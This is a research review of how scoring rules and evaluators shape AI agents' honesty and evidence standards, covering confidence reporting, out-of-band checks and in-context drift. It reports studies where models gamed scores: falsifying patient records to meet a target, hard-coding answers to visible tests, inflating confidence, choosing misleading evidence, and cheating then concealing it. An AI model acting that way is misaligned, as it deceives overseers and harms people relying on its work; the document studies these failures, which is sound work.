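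OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends penalties of this form for the tests that developers use to compare models. Most influential tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits it doesn't know. The paper also recommends stating the threshold and penalty in the instructions, so that the model doesn't have to infer how it will be scored.

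The penalty for a false claim affects both whether a claim is worth filing and whether checking it is worth the sales agent's time. With a penalty of L = 1, an unchecked claim that is true 60% of the time is worth 0.2 points, so the agent should file it if it has no other use for its time. But because a check takes only four minutes, the agent earns more by checking, 9 points against 6. If a check took eight minutes, the agent would earn only 5.4 points by checking and would go back to filing unchecked claims.

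With L = 3, each unchecked claim loses 0.6 points on average, so the agent has to check its claims or file nothing, however slow the checks are. The company can therefore make unchecked claims lose points on average by setting t above their accuracy. An agent that can tell its better drafts from its worse ones may still file the better ones unchecked, which does no harm if its confidence in them is justified.

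The scheme depends on the agent knowing how reliable its claims are. With a penalty of L = 3, an agent that is 90% sure of claims that are true 60% of the time would keep submitting them, expecting to gain 0.6 points per claim but losing 0.6 on average. Applying the penalty also requires checking the answer, so the scheme has the weaknesses of whatever program, judge or auditor does the checking.

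Giving points for abstention is risky because the company would again be rewarding a count. If the agent earned 0.1 points each time it declined to make a claim, and declining took half a minute, it could earn 12 points an hour by declining 120 times, more than the 9 points it earns from careful work with L = 1.

Agarwal and colleagues saw a related failure with a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on programming problems that it could answer or decline. When the model trained alone and received a positive reward for declining, it learned to decline almost everything. They also trained a solver together with an auditor that wrote tests to expose bugs, while a program periodically chose new rewards for both. With this setup, the share of held-out problems with a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed near 60% when the rewards were fixed or the solver trained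 alone.

On a different set of 400 programming tasks, this solver gave wrong solutions to 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But it solved fewer tasks because it declined more often. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

### Confidence reports that also win selection

An evaluator can ask the agent how confident it is and score that number, instead of using a fixed threshold. One common rule, based on the Brier score, gives a score of 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent whose actual confidence is q expects to score (r − q)² lower by reporting r than by reporting q, so it does best to report q. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

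The incentive can fail if the report also affects the agent's reward in another way. Suppose the company sends only the two most confident findings to its managers, and the agent earns a bonus b for a finding that reaches them. Under the Brier rule, exaggerating its confidence by d lowers the agent's expected score by only d². If b is 0.1, the agent gains from any exaggeration smaller than about 0.32 that gets its finding selected. Near the cutoff, a very small exaggeration is enough.

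*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real models. Six agents reported their confidence in material they had found for 200 web queries, and the system selected two agents for each query. When selection was the only reward, average reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and about 96% of the agents with something to gain exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 52% still crossed. The material was fixed before the agents reported, so only their claims about it had changed.

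Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy called audited pivot scoring. It subtracts the benefit of being selected, so that selection alone brings no gain. It also deducts the value that other agents lose when an agent displaces them, as judged by the displaced agents' own reports. Random audits establish the true outcomes, which are used to credit the agent for useful material and to give its confidence a Brier score. To make up for the missing audits, the system divides each audited reward by the audit rate.

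When real models could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, only 0.8% crossed the cutoff under this scheme, against 75.3% under the Brier score alone. A simpler scheme kept the Brier score and subtracted the benefit of selection, but had no displacement charge. Under it, 2.1% crossed the cutoff, but it reproduced the ideal selection for more queries, 92.5% instead of 85.5%. The tool did the difficult calculation, so these results don't show that models would respond as well without it.

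Zhou and colleagues studied the scheme's weaknesses in replays, where an optimization program chose the reports. With a 10% audit rate, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full audits in one set of tasks and 30 times in another. When the estimated benefit of selection was off by 5%, the ideal selection remained intact in only 46.5% of cases. The scheme also gives an agent no incentive to gather more evidence, since it rewards honesty about claims the agent has already prepared.

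### Out-of-band evaluators

An out-of-band evaluator checks the state of the world directly instead of relying on the agent's account of its work. One example is a program that re-runs the sales agent's analyses on company records, if the agent can't alter the program or the records. Others measure results that appear only after the agent has acted, such as the number of customers who order again.

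Park and Choi compared this approach with two evaluators that depended on what the agent had written or changed. An agent edited a website's signup pages to increase signups. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear button, their file size, the number of steps and the text length. The agent had no access to the simulator. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and the evaluator either accepted it or restored the previous version.

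One evaluator accepted any change the agent made and described as an improvement. Another was a stronger language model that read the full pages, the changes and its own past verdicts. It was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups. The out-of-band evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. Park and Choi ran each version three times for six cycles, starting from about 33 signups.

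| Average over three runs | Agent's own report | Strong judge | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of six | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Accepted changes that did not help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Helpful changes rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Proposed changes that did not help | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Highest number of signups reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final number of signups | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

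The agent described every one of its 54 changes as an improvement. In one run evaluated by its own report, it raised signups from 33 to 104 in three cycles, then added customer praise and other standard marketing features, which lowered signups to 91. The strong judge was more selective, but it still accepted some harmful changes and rejected some helpful ones. For example, it accepted a new page header and list of benefits that made the page larger and so reduced signups by 23.

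The out-of-band evaluator's rule guarantees its score of zero, so that score is not a finding. The comparison also depends on how an unhelpful change is defined. Park and Choi originally planned to count only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that definition all three evaluators score zero, because every unhelpful change that the first two accepted was harmful. Park and Choi reasonably broadened the definition to include harmful changes, and they reported both results.

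The judge did much better when it could tell from the page whether the work had succeeded. In a second task, the page had to meet five stated requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The judge accepted no unhelpful changes there, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were unhelpful. On the signup task, the judge could read every page but could not know how each feature affected the simulated customers. A judge may therefore be enough for tasks with visible requirements, which would save a company the expense of an out-of-band evaluator.

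Park and Choi also tested whether the out-of-band evaluator had helped because it told the agent how many signups each change gained or lost. When it reported only whether each change was accepted or rejected, the final number of signups was 110, close to the original 113. With three runs per version, this is weak evidence that the agent didn't need the numbers.

Real signups would be harder to use than simulated ones. The simulator responded at once and without noise, whereas real traffic varies from day to day. Measured signups will rise about half the time even when a change has no effect, so a rule that accepts any change followed by a rise will accept many useless changes. The evaluator would need more visitors or a longer test, and the agent would wait longer for a result.

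Even a number that the agent can't falsify may be the wrong one to reward. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The simulator counted 7 more signups, so by that measure the change was an improvement. The judge rejected the change because it would merely add unverified signups, and Park and Choi scored the rejection as a mistake. A company that wanted real customers would probably have agreed with the judge, because signups are only a proxy for customers, even when they are counted out-of-band.

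The experiment also doesn't show that a better evaluator made the agent more careful. The agent proposed unhelpful changes at the same rate, 56%, under all three evaluators. The out-of-band evaluator protected the website by rejecting those changes, but the agent kept proposing them. In their discussion, Park and Choi mention a lower rate under the out-of-band evaluator, but their reported figures don't support this. Six cycles may be too few for an agent's habits to change, and three runs with one agent model could easily miss a moderate effect. Park and Choi planned to compare rewards for process with rewards for outcomes, which bears more directly on whether rewarding output counts lowers standards, but they did not run that comparison.

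Behaviour did seem to change in one reported real-world deployment. For about six weeks, an agent working on a consumer website judged its own cycles by whether they had produced new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The operators then began to reward real outcomes and had a separate program check them. Over the next few cycles, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes. Because the operators changed the reward and the evaluator together, on a single website with no comparison group, the case can't show which change mattered. The agent may also have shifted so quickly simply because it had read the new rule.

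## How agents respond at once to what is scored

Researchers can measure an agent's immediate response to a scoring rule by giving fresh copies of the agent the same task and changing only the sentence that states the goal or the score. Because the copies have no history, past exposure can't explain a difference between them. There may be no difference, as with the rate of unhelpful proposals in Park and Choi's website experiment, or the difference may be close to total.

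### Choosing the evidence a verifier sees

In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic asked language models to help find the equation behind simulated data. The data showed how a quantity, such as the concentration of a substance in a moving fluid, changed over time and space. A program, the verifier, checked whether any of 92 combinations of standard mathematical terms explained the data. It then identified an equation, rejected all 92 combinations, or gave no verdict. A rejection means the data involves physics that none of the combinations covers.

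The verifier worked from a numerical summary of the data. Each summary sampled the data at 7, 13 or 25 points in time and weighted the samples with two to five wave-shaped functions, so there were twelve possible summaries. The rules allowed all twelve, and the model's only decision was which one to use. It couldn't change the data, the verifier or the thresholds for a verdict.

Some summaries are much better than others. In Oikonomou and Raonic's 1,500 test cases where the correct equation was on the list, the verifier rejected the list every time with the summary that used seven points and five waves, and never with the one that used 25 points and two waves. Seven points are too few to follow the fastest of five waves, so the calculation is inaccurate and the verifier treats the numerical error as missing physics.

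The scoring rule favoured the bad, coarse summary. Like a counting evaluator, it gave 10 points for any definite verdict, right or wrong. It then added up to 1 point for an identified equation, or up to 4 points for a rejection, depending on how badly the equations fitted. In one case, the coarse summary earned 13.77 points for a false rejection, while a finer one earned 10.87 for the correct equation. A program that always picked the highest-scoring summary got all 1,500 cases wrong.

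Three Claude models then chose from a table of the twelve summaries with their verdicts, scores and fit statistics. Each time, the instruction was either to be accurate, to be decisive, to maximize the score or to report missing physics. Each choice was a separate call with no memory of earlier ones. The table below shows how many verdicts were wrong in 180 cases where the correct equation was on the list.

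| Instruction | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximize the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

Telling Opus 4.8 to maximize the score raised its error rate from about 1% to 97%. The instruction did not mention missing physics, but the models reported it anyway because doing so earned a higher score. Row position in the table alone does not explain the errors. When Oikonomou and Raonic shuffled the rows in a subset of cases, the three models' wrong verdicts under the score instruction rose from 133 to 159 out of 180.

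### A standard known but not applied

The models made very few errors when told to be accurate, so they could tell a good summary from a bad one. The table also contained good reason to doubt the coarse summary. In the case described above, nine of the twelve summaries led to the correct equation, two were inconclusive, and only the coarse one led to a rejection.

In separate prompts, Oikonomou and Raonic asked the same models which summary they trusted least. Opus 4.8 named the one with seven points and five waves in 188 of 216 cases. In those 188 cases, it had chosen that summary twice when asked to be accurate and 175 times when asked to report missing physics. Sonnet 4.6 named it in 158 cases and had chosen it in 154 of them when asked to report missing physics. Haiku 4.5 named it in 163 cases and had chosen it in 156 of them under the same request.

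This is the pattern to expect from an agent that has an evidence standard but doesn't apply it. If the score had changed what the models counted as good evidence, they should have begun to trust the coarse summary. However, the models answered the trust question and made the choice in separate calls, so a model may have judged the summaries' quality only when asked and never considered it while maximizing the score. Oikonomou and Raonic therefore make no claim about the models' beliefs or intentions. "Known" here means that the model could give the right judgment when asked.

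The setting was also narrow. All three models came from one company, and they had to pick one of the twelve summaries in a single turn. They couldn't run another test or object that the score rewarded false rejections. An agent with more freedom might do better, or it might find more ways to raise the score.

### Requiring several summaries to agree

As a remedy, Oikonomou and Raonic tested a rule that takes the choice away from the agent. The rule compares the four summaries that use the same number of time points and accepts a verdict only if all four lead to it, with the same equation if they identify one. If no such group agrees, the system gives no answer. They compared this rule with picking the highest score and with always using the summary that has 25 time points and five waves (the "fixed fine view").

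| Rule | Main test (1,800 cases): correct / wrong / unanswered | PDEBench (900 cases): correct / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 300 / 1,500 / 0 | 828 / 72 / 0 |
| Four summaries agree | 1,435 / 3 / 362 | 645 / 0 / 255 |
| Fixed fine view | 1,442 / 41 / 317 | 900 / 0 / 0 |

On the main test, the agreement rule nearly eliminated wrong verdicts but left a fifth of the cases unanswered. It made 38 fewer errors than the fixed fine view and left 45 more cases unanswered. The agreement rule did worse on PDEBench, a public collection of simulated physics data, where the fixed fine view answered every case correctly. It left 255 of those cases unanswered, including all 180 in which one diffusion term was missing from the list.

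Agreement can't remove an error that all four summaries share. In another test, on two-dimensional data, the rule accepted 6,761 definite verdicts in cases where the correct equation was on the list, and all of them were wrong. Even the high-resolution reference was often wrong in that test, so the result isn't a fair estimate of how the rule performs with a sound verifier.

After seeing the results, Oikonomou and Raonic also searched for better values of two constants in the scoring formula, and the best ones reduced the score-maximizing program's errors from 180 out of 180 to 13. The fixed fine view suggests a simpler precaution: the sales company could decide in advance which records to use and which test each finding must pass. The agent then couldn't try several tests and submit the one with the most favourable result.

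### Agents under performance targets

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put twelve models into 40 simulated workplaces where they could read and change files. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives each agent ethical, legal or safety rules and a performance target that conflicts with them. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model changed the records of the other 25 so that they would qualify too, and described this as a correction of data quality.

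Every scenario has one version in which the agent is ordered to reach the target and another in which it is only told that reaching the target matters. Four language models judged each run, and Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation if the median judge considered it intentional misconduct. Violations ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

Models broke the rules slightly more often when ordered to reach the target than when only told that it mattered. In the 473 pairs with a valid result for both versions, they committed violations in 159 runs (34%) under the order and in 139 (29%) under the softer wording. They did so under both versions in 109 pairs, only under the order in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. Each model ran each version once, so some of the differences within pairs may be due to chance.

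The setting sometimes mattered more than the strength of the order. In two scenarios, the agent had to do nearly the same work: analyse experimental data, check whether the results met a statistical threshold and write a report. When the report was for a journal submission, 66.7% of runs involved a violation, compared with 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. An evidence standard measured in one setting therefore may not hold in another. Because both versions of every scenario mention a target, ODCV-Bench can't show how the same agents would have behaved without one.

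Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. The eleven models that had committed violations each recognized between 60.9% and 95.7% of their own as unethical, or 247 of 298 in total. This is consistent with the models having a standard that they don't apply. However, the judging prompt weakens this evidence because it explained that putting a target ahead of ethical or safety constraints counts as misconduct, an explanation the models didn't have while working.

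Newer models still vary widely in how often they reward hack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. The article doesn't describe the scenarios, so these rates are hard to compare with those from ODCV-Bench. With a range this wide, a researcher would still need to measure the immediate response separately for each model.

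### Visible and hidden tests

Agents can also respond to a score by leaving out whatever it doesn't cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

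Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some small programs were hard to get right and some large ones divided easily into parts.

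Few of these gaps came from deliberate exploits. In a typical failure, an agent wrote a database whose features each worked alone but failed in combination, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. In the most extreme exploit, an agent that should have written a compiler instead wrote a program that recognized the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program around the agent kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

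A gap can mean that the agent ignored unscored requirements or that it couldn't meet them. Zhao and colleagues partly separated these explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The database gap then fell from 35 points to 9, so those agents could do much of the missing work once the score covered it. The compiler gap grew by 25 points, which suggests that the task was too hard. On several other tasks the extra tests made little difference. The drop in the database gap was an immediate response to what was scored, but the size of a gap alone doesn't show such a response.

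Giving the agents more time did not reliably narrow the gap either. It stayed above zero as the search went on, and in several setups it grew. A longer search also gives the surrounding program more chances to find and keep a solution that passes only the visible tests, so a growing gap does not necessarily mean that the agents' standards fell over time.

### Scoring a run that cheats

When agents respond to a score in unintended ways, researchers have to decide how to count the results. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public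 model METR had tested with its standard agent setup.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all of them come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the suite's 228 tasks taking 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported.

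METR did not run the model with different goals, so its figures don't measure how the model immediately responds to a change in goals. But it believes the prompt and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Anyone comparing two scoring rules should therefore keep all other wording the same and decide before the experiment how to count runs that cheat.

### Obedience and gaming

One objection to these findings is that the agents were merely following instructions, and it is a strong one for part of the equation experiment. The prompt told the models to maximize a score, all twelve summaries were permitted, and the coarse one usually scored highest. Opus 4.8 made more errors than Haiku 4.5, possibly because it followed the instruction better. Its choices show that the score was bad without showing that the model was dishonest.

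The instruction to report missing physics is more ambiguous. Someone asked to report missing deliveries would normally report none if everything had arrived, but the models almost always chose the summary that produced a report of missing physics. They may have read the instruction as a demand for that conclusion, and the forced choice gave them no chance to ask what it meant.

The objection is weaker for ODCV-Bench, because those agents also had instructions to respect certain rules. An agent that falsifies medical records to reach a target obeys one instruction by breaking another. In 139 runs, the agent violated the rules without any direct order to reach the target. Claude Opus 4.7 violated no rules in its 80 runs, whereas the later Opus 4.8 chose the misleading summary almost every time it had to maximize the score. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is what one would expect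 if a model does what it is told and also respects explicit limits.

One way to distinguish obedience from gaming is to ask whether the agent could tell the company what it had done and still keep its points. Suppose the company tells the sales agent to file as many findings as possible. If the agent files 30 and labels them untested, it has obeyed, and the company can fix the problem by asking for something else. If it labels them confirmed, it is gaming the score, because it gets credit for checks it didn't do. Concealment is therefore stronger evidence of gaming than a high score. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

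A score can mislead even when the agent has done nothing wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked an agent for an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted a published design already known to be optimal and received full marks. Looking up a published answer can be acceptable, but the marks then don't show that the agent can design such a procedure. Shao and colleagues measure this effect by subtracting the agent's score without the shortcut from its score with the shortcut, which requires no judgment about the agent's motives.

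A researcher can measure how far an agent's checking falls immediately after the score changes without first deciding whether the agent is following instructions or gaming the score. The distinction matters more when studying whether the change persists after the instruction is removed, because mere obedience should end at that point.

### The baseline for any claim of drift

Suppose the company runs two sales agents for 20 days, one under a counting evaluator and one under a verifying evaluator. At the end, the first re-tests 45% of its findings and the second 80%, a gap of 35 points. If fresh copies re-test 50% and 80% on their first day under the same two rules, 30 of those points were there from the start, and only the remaining 5 could be drift. In statistical terms, the immediate response is a difference in level and drift is a difference in slope.

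The first day alone may be a poor baseline if the tasks get longer, since SpecBench's gaps grew with program size. The company should therefore also give the day 20 tasks to a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory, under the same scoring rule. If the fresh copy also re-tests 45% of its findings, the experienced agent's history has had no visible effect. The company would need to repeat this with several copies, since a 5-point difference between two agents could easily be chance.

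A very large immediate response can also hide drift. When the instruction was to report missing physics, the three Claude models were wrong in 179 or 180 of 180 cases on their first and only attempt, so exposure could hardly have made them worse. An experiment on drift needs a scoring rule that only partly changes behaviour on the first day, so that the agent can still get better or worse.

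## How repeated scoring changes an agent whose weights stay fixed

After 20 days under an evaluator that rewards output counts, a sales agent may re-test fewer findings than a fresh copy with the same weights. Unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from the text the model reads or from settings in the program around it. By then, that text may include scores, notes, old reports, rewritten instructions and other agents' work.

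Developers often change agents deliberately without changing their weights. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that revising an agent's instructions, memory and control program avoids the cost of retraining and works even when developers have no access to the weights. The same kinds of revisions can also introduce habits that a scoring rule encourages.

| Channel | What the system stores | How it alters the next decision | What would block it |
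|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in a conversation | Drafts, comments and scores | The model revises towards whatever the last comments favoured | A new conversation, and a judge that hasn't seen the earlier drafts |
| Memory | Notes or past cases with their rewards | The model reads which behaviour earned a reward in similar cases | Leaving rewards out of the memory, or emptying it |
| The agent's own work | Earlier actions and reports | The model continues the pattern | Showing the model only its latest steps, or none |
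| Rewritten instructions | A new prompt | Every later task starts from it | Restoring the old prompt |
| Other agents' work | Messages, shared files and inherited records | The model treats the work as an example | Keeping the agents' records apart |

### Feedback within one conversation

A score can become misleading after only a few rounds of feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a language model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Human graders then scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing what had come before.

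When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, it scored the originals about the same as the human graders did but rated the rewritten essays much higher. In the last round, the graders' scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the graders' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

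This is in-context reward hacking, in which the evaluator's scores rise while the real quality stays flat or falls, even though the weights don't change. Much of the change was in the judge's scoring. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so clearing the judge's context would remove most of the inflation, but it wouldn't improve the essays.

The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when one of them saw three rounds and the other saw one, so the judge's access to earlier rounds did not cause the gap by itself. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. A company that uses one model as both agent and evaluator should at least withhold the agent's working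 record from the evaluator, while still providing the evidence behind each finding.

In the same year, another group, also led by a researcher named Pan, studied side effects. As Pan and colleagues summarize that work, a model that repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results while they were revising code, and found that even the latest models often changed their code to fit the faulty feedback. These experiments measured the quality of essays, tweets and code, but not how much evidence a model required.

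### Memories of what earned a reward

An agent's memory can carry lessons from one conversation into the next. Some systems store the reward directly. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026), an agent attempts a task repeatedly, and the system turns the score changes into a numerical credit for each action, which guides later attempts. If the evaluator counts findings, a memory like this would probably credit the agent for filing a finding but not for re-testing it.

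*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes other agents that save whole cases of highly rated work and later retrieve those most similar to the current case. Behaviour that earned a good rating under particular conditions can then spread to situations where it does harm.

In one example from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer service agent with a memory of past cases began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. None of the models behaved unsafely in these tests when they had no memory, so emptying the memory should remove the problem. The change could also be abrupt, apparently because a single incident in the memory triggered it. An average over many agents might therefore show a smooth decline even if each agent had changed suddenly.

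An agent may also remember how to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had each model play 20 series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game. The games contained a planted exploit, and the model's memory lasted from game to game within a series. Models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

A model that finds the exploit in its fourth game may have been willing to cheat from the first without knowing how. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which calls hacking "addictive". A researcher could test it by telling fresh copies about the exploit at the start. If they used it as often as models that had found it themselves, experience would have changed the models' knowledge but not their willingness to cheat.

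In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether an evaluator's preferences can reach an agent that it never scored. A first agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to store. A second agent read the stored answers while working on new questions. Liu compared the scores of its answers with the scores of those it gave when an evaluator without this preference had chosen what to store. The distance between the two sets of scores is zero if the memory makes no difference.

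For an older DeepSeek chat model, the distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell to 2.03 when a language model first merged and summarized the stored answers, perhaps because the summaries were shorter. The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect, though Liu tested Sonnet with only one random seed.

Liu also tried an evaluator that favoured phrases such as "studies show". This memory experiment comes closest to testing evidence standards, although such phrases only make a claim look well supported. The preference did not pass to the second agent in any of 15 controlled runs. One earlier run had shown a large effect, but Liu could not reproduce it.

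### An agent's own work as a precedent

Old work can influence an agent even if the record contains no scores, because language models tend to continue the patterns they read. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models doing a long series of simple steps made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but showing them only the most recent steps helped considerably. According to a summary of this work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were affected too, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show that a model accepts weaker evidence.

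In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied a similar effect on goals. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio and had to either maximize profit or minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. In the simulation, profitable companies had high emissions, so the goals conflicted. Each step was one quarter of trading, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

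The main measure compares each run with a baseline run without pressure or a change of goal:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. The researchers set negative drift values to zero.

In one test, agents were assigned a goal of either profit or low emissions and received 30 quarters of news and emails urging them towards the other. With an ordinary prompt, drift reached between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, telling agents to pursue only their assigned goal, reduced drift substantially. Because the pressure continued throughout the test, these figures may include an immediate response to it.

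Another test was closer to removing a scoring rule. Agents whose main goal was low emissions first had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters, then return to their main goal for ten. Continuing to invest for profit after the return counted as carry-over. Three of the four models showed more carry-over after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, showing no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. But it failed to sell many of its old high-emission shares in the hardest condition, which combined 64 quarters of profit-seeking with pressure from emails and news.

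Arike and colleagues then examined why longer profit phases had this effect:

- They replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was much lower for most models, so a long context was not enough to cause it.
- They kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern. Most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, however.
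- They emptied the context after the profit phase but left the portfolio unchanged. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase.

The last result suggests that clearing the context would end this type of carry-over, though it comes from ten runs per condition, half as many as the main experiment. If re-testing works the same way, the sales agent's old reports could keep it filing untested findings after the counting stops.

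*Inherited Goal Drift* reports a further test on later models. Each agent pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in its standing instructions to low emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting.

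The models that didn't switch may have missed the edit, so anyone testing for carry-over should state the new rule in the latest message.

### Strategies that win comparisons

An agent can also adapt through a few stored numbers. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used an agent that chose among 11 strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task. In every round, the agent answered once with a randomly drawn strategy and once with a fixed strategy of reasoning step by step. A judge chose the better answer. The program added 0.08 to the drawn strategy's probability if that strategy won and subtracted 0.04 if it lost, then rescaled all 11 probabilities to sum to 1.

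Each strategy starts with about a 9% chance of being chosen. One win raises this to about 16%, and one loss lowers it to about 5%. After 30 rounds, the agent may rely heavily on a few strategies that the judge scores highly.

Liu then tested whether preferences formed on one kind of task carried over to another. Some agents trained on visual tasks from a fresh start, and others after training on text tasks. The coupling coefficient compares their final probabilities:

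γ = ‖w_after text − w_fresh‖ / ‖w_fresh‖

Each w is a list of the 11 probabilities, and the double bars mean ordinary geometric length. If both agents end with the same probabilities, γ is 0. If each ends up using a single strategy, and the two strategies differ, γ is √2, or about 1.41.

Average γ was between 1.06 and 1.18 in four of the eight conditions, and between 0 and 0.19 in the other four. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June through a different access service, γ was 1.25. Liu attributes the zeros to an unannounced update to GPT-4o.

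A technical fault seems at least as likely. Because the program draws strategies at random, two training runs should almost never end with identical probabilities. They would be identical if the judge's verdicts never changed the probabilities. The test procedure in *EPC* (2026) skips the update whenever the program can't read the judge's reply. If every reply was unreadable, γ would be exactly zero.

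High values of γ are also hard to interpret. A strategy that scores well early by luck is more likely to be drawn again, so two agents that start fresh could end up favouring different strategies. Researchers would have to compare such agents to learn how much of γ is due to chance.

The experiment is a weak test of evidence standards. The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each answer, while step-by-step answers averaged 1,428, so evidence presented later could not affect the verdict. Answers written with the same strategy were also hardly more alike in wording than answers written with different ones. Liu concludes that the judge's preferences concerned format and style. Clearing the agent's conversation would not undo what it had learned, because the program stores the probabilities separately and someone would have to reset them.

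### Instructions that a program rewrites

Some systems improve their own instructions without human help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems, mostly to review contracts. One model, the optimizer, proposes a change to the agent's prompt. The system runs the agent on a set of test cases, an evaluator grades the results, and the system keeps the change if the pass rate doesn't fall.

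A loop of this kind inflated the acceptance rate for rationales in Wahi's production system without improving precision. The optimizer had changed the style of the rationales by making the agent begin each one with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. Another loop deleted the scoring rubric from a prompt for judging code. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the program substituted a default rating of 3 for each one. These defaults happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system kept the empty prompt.

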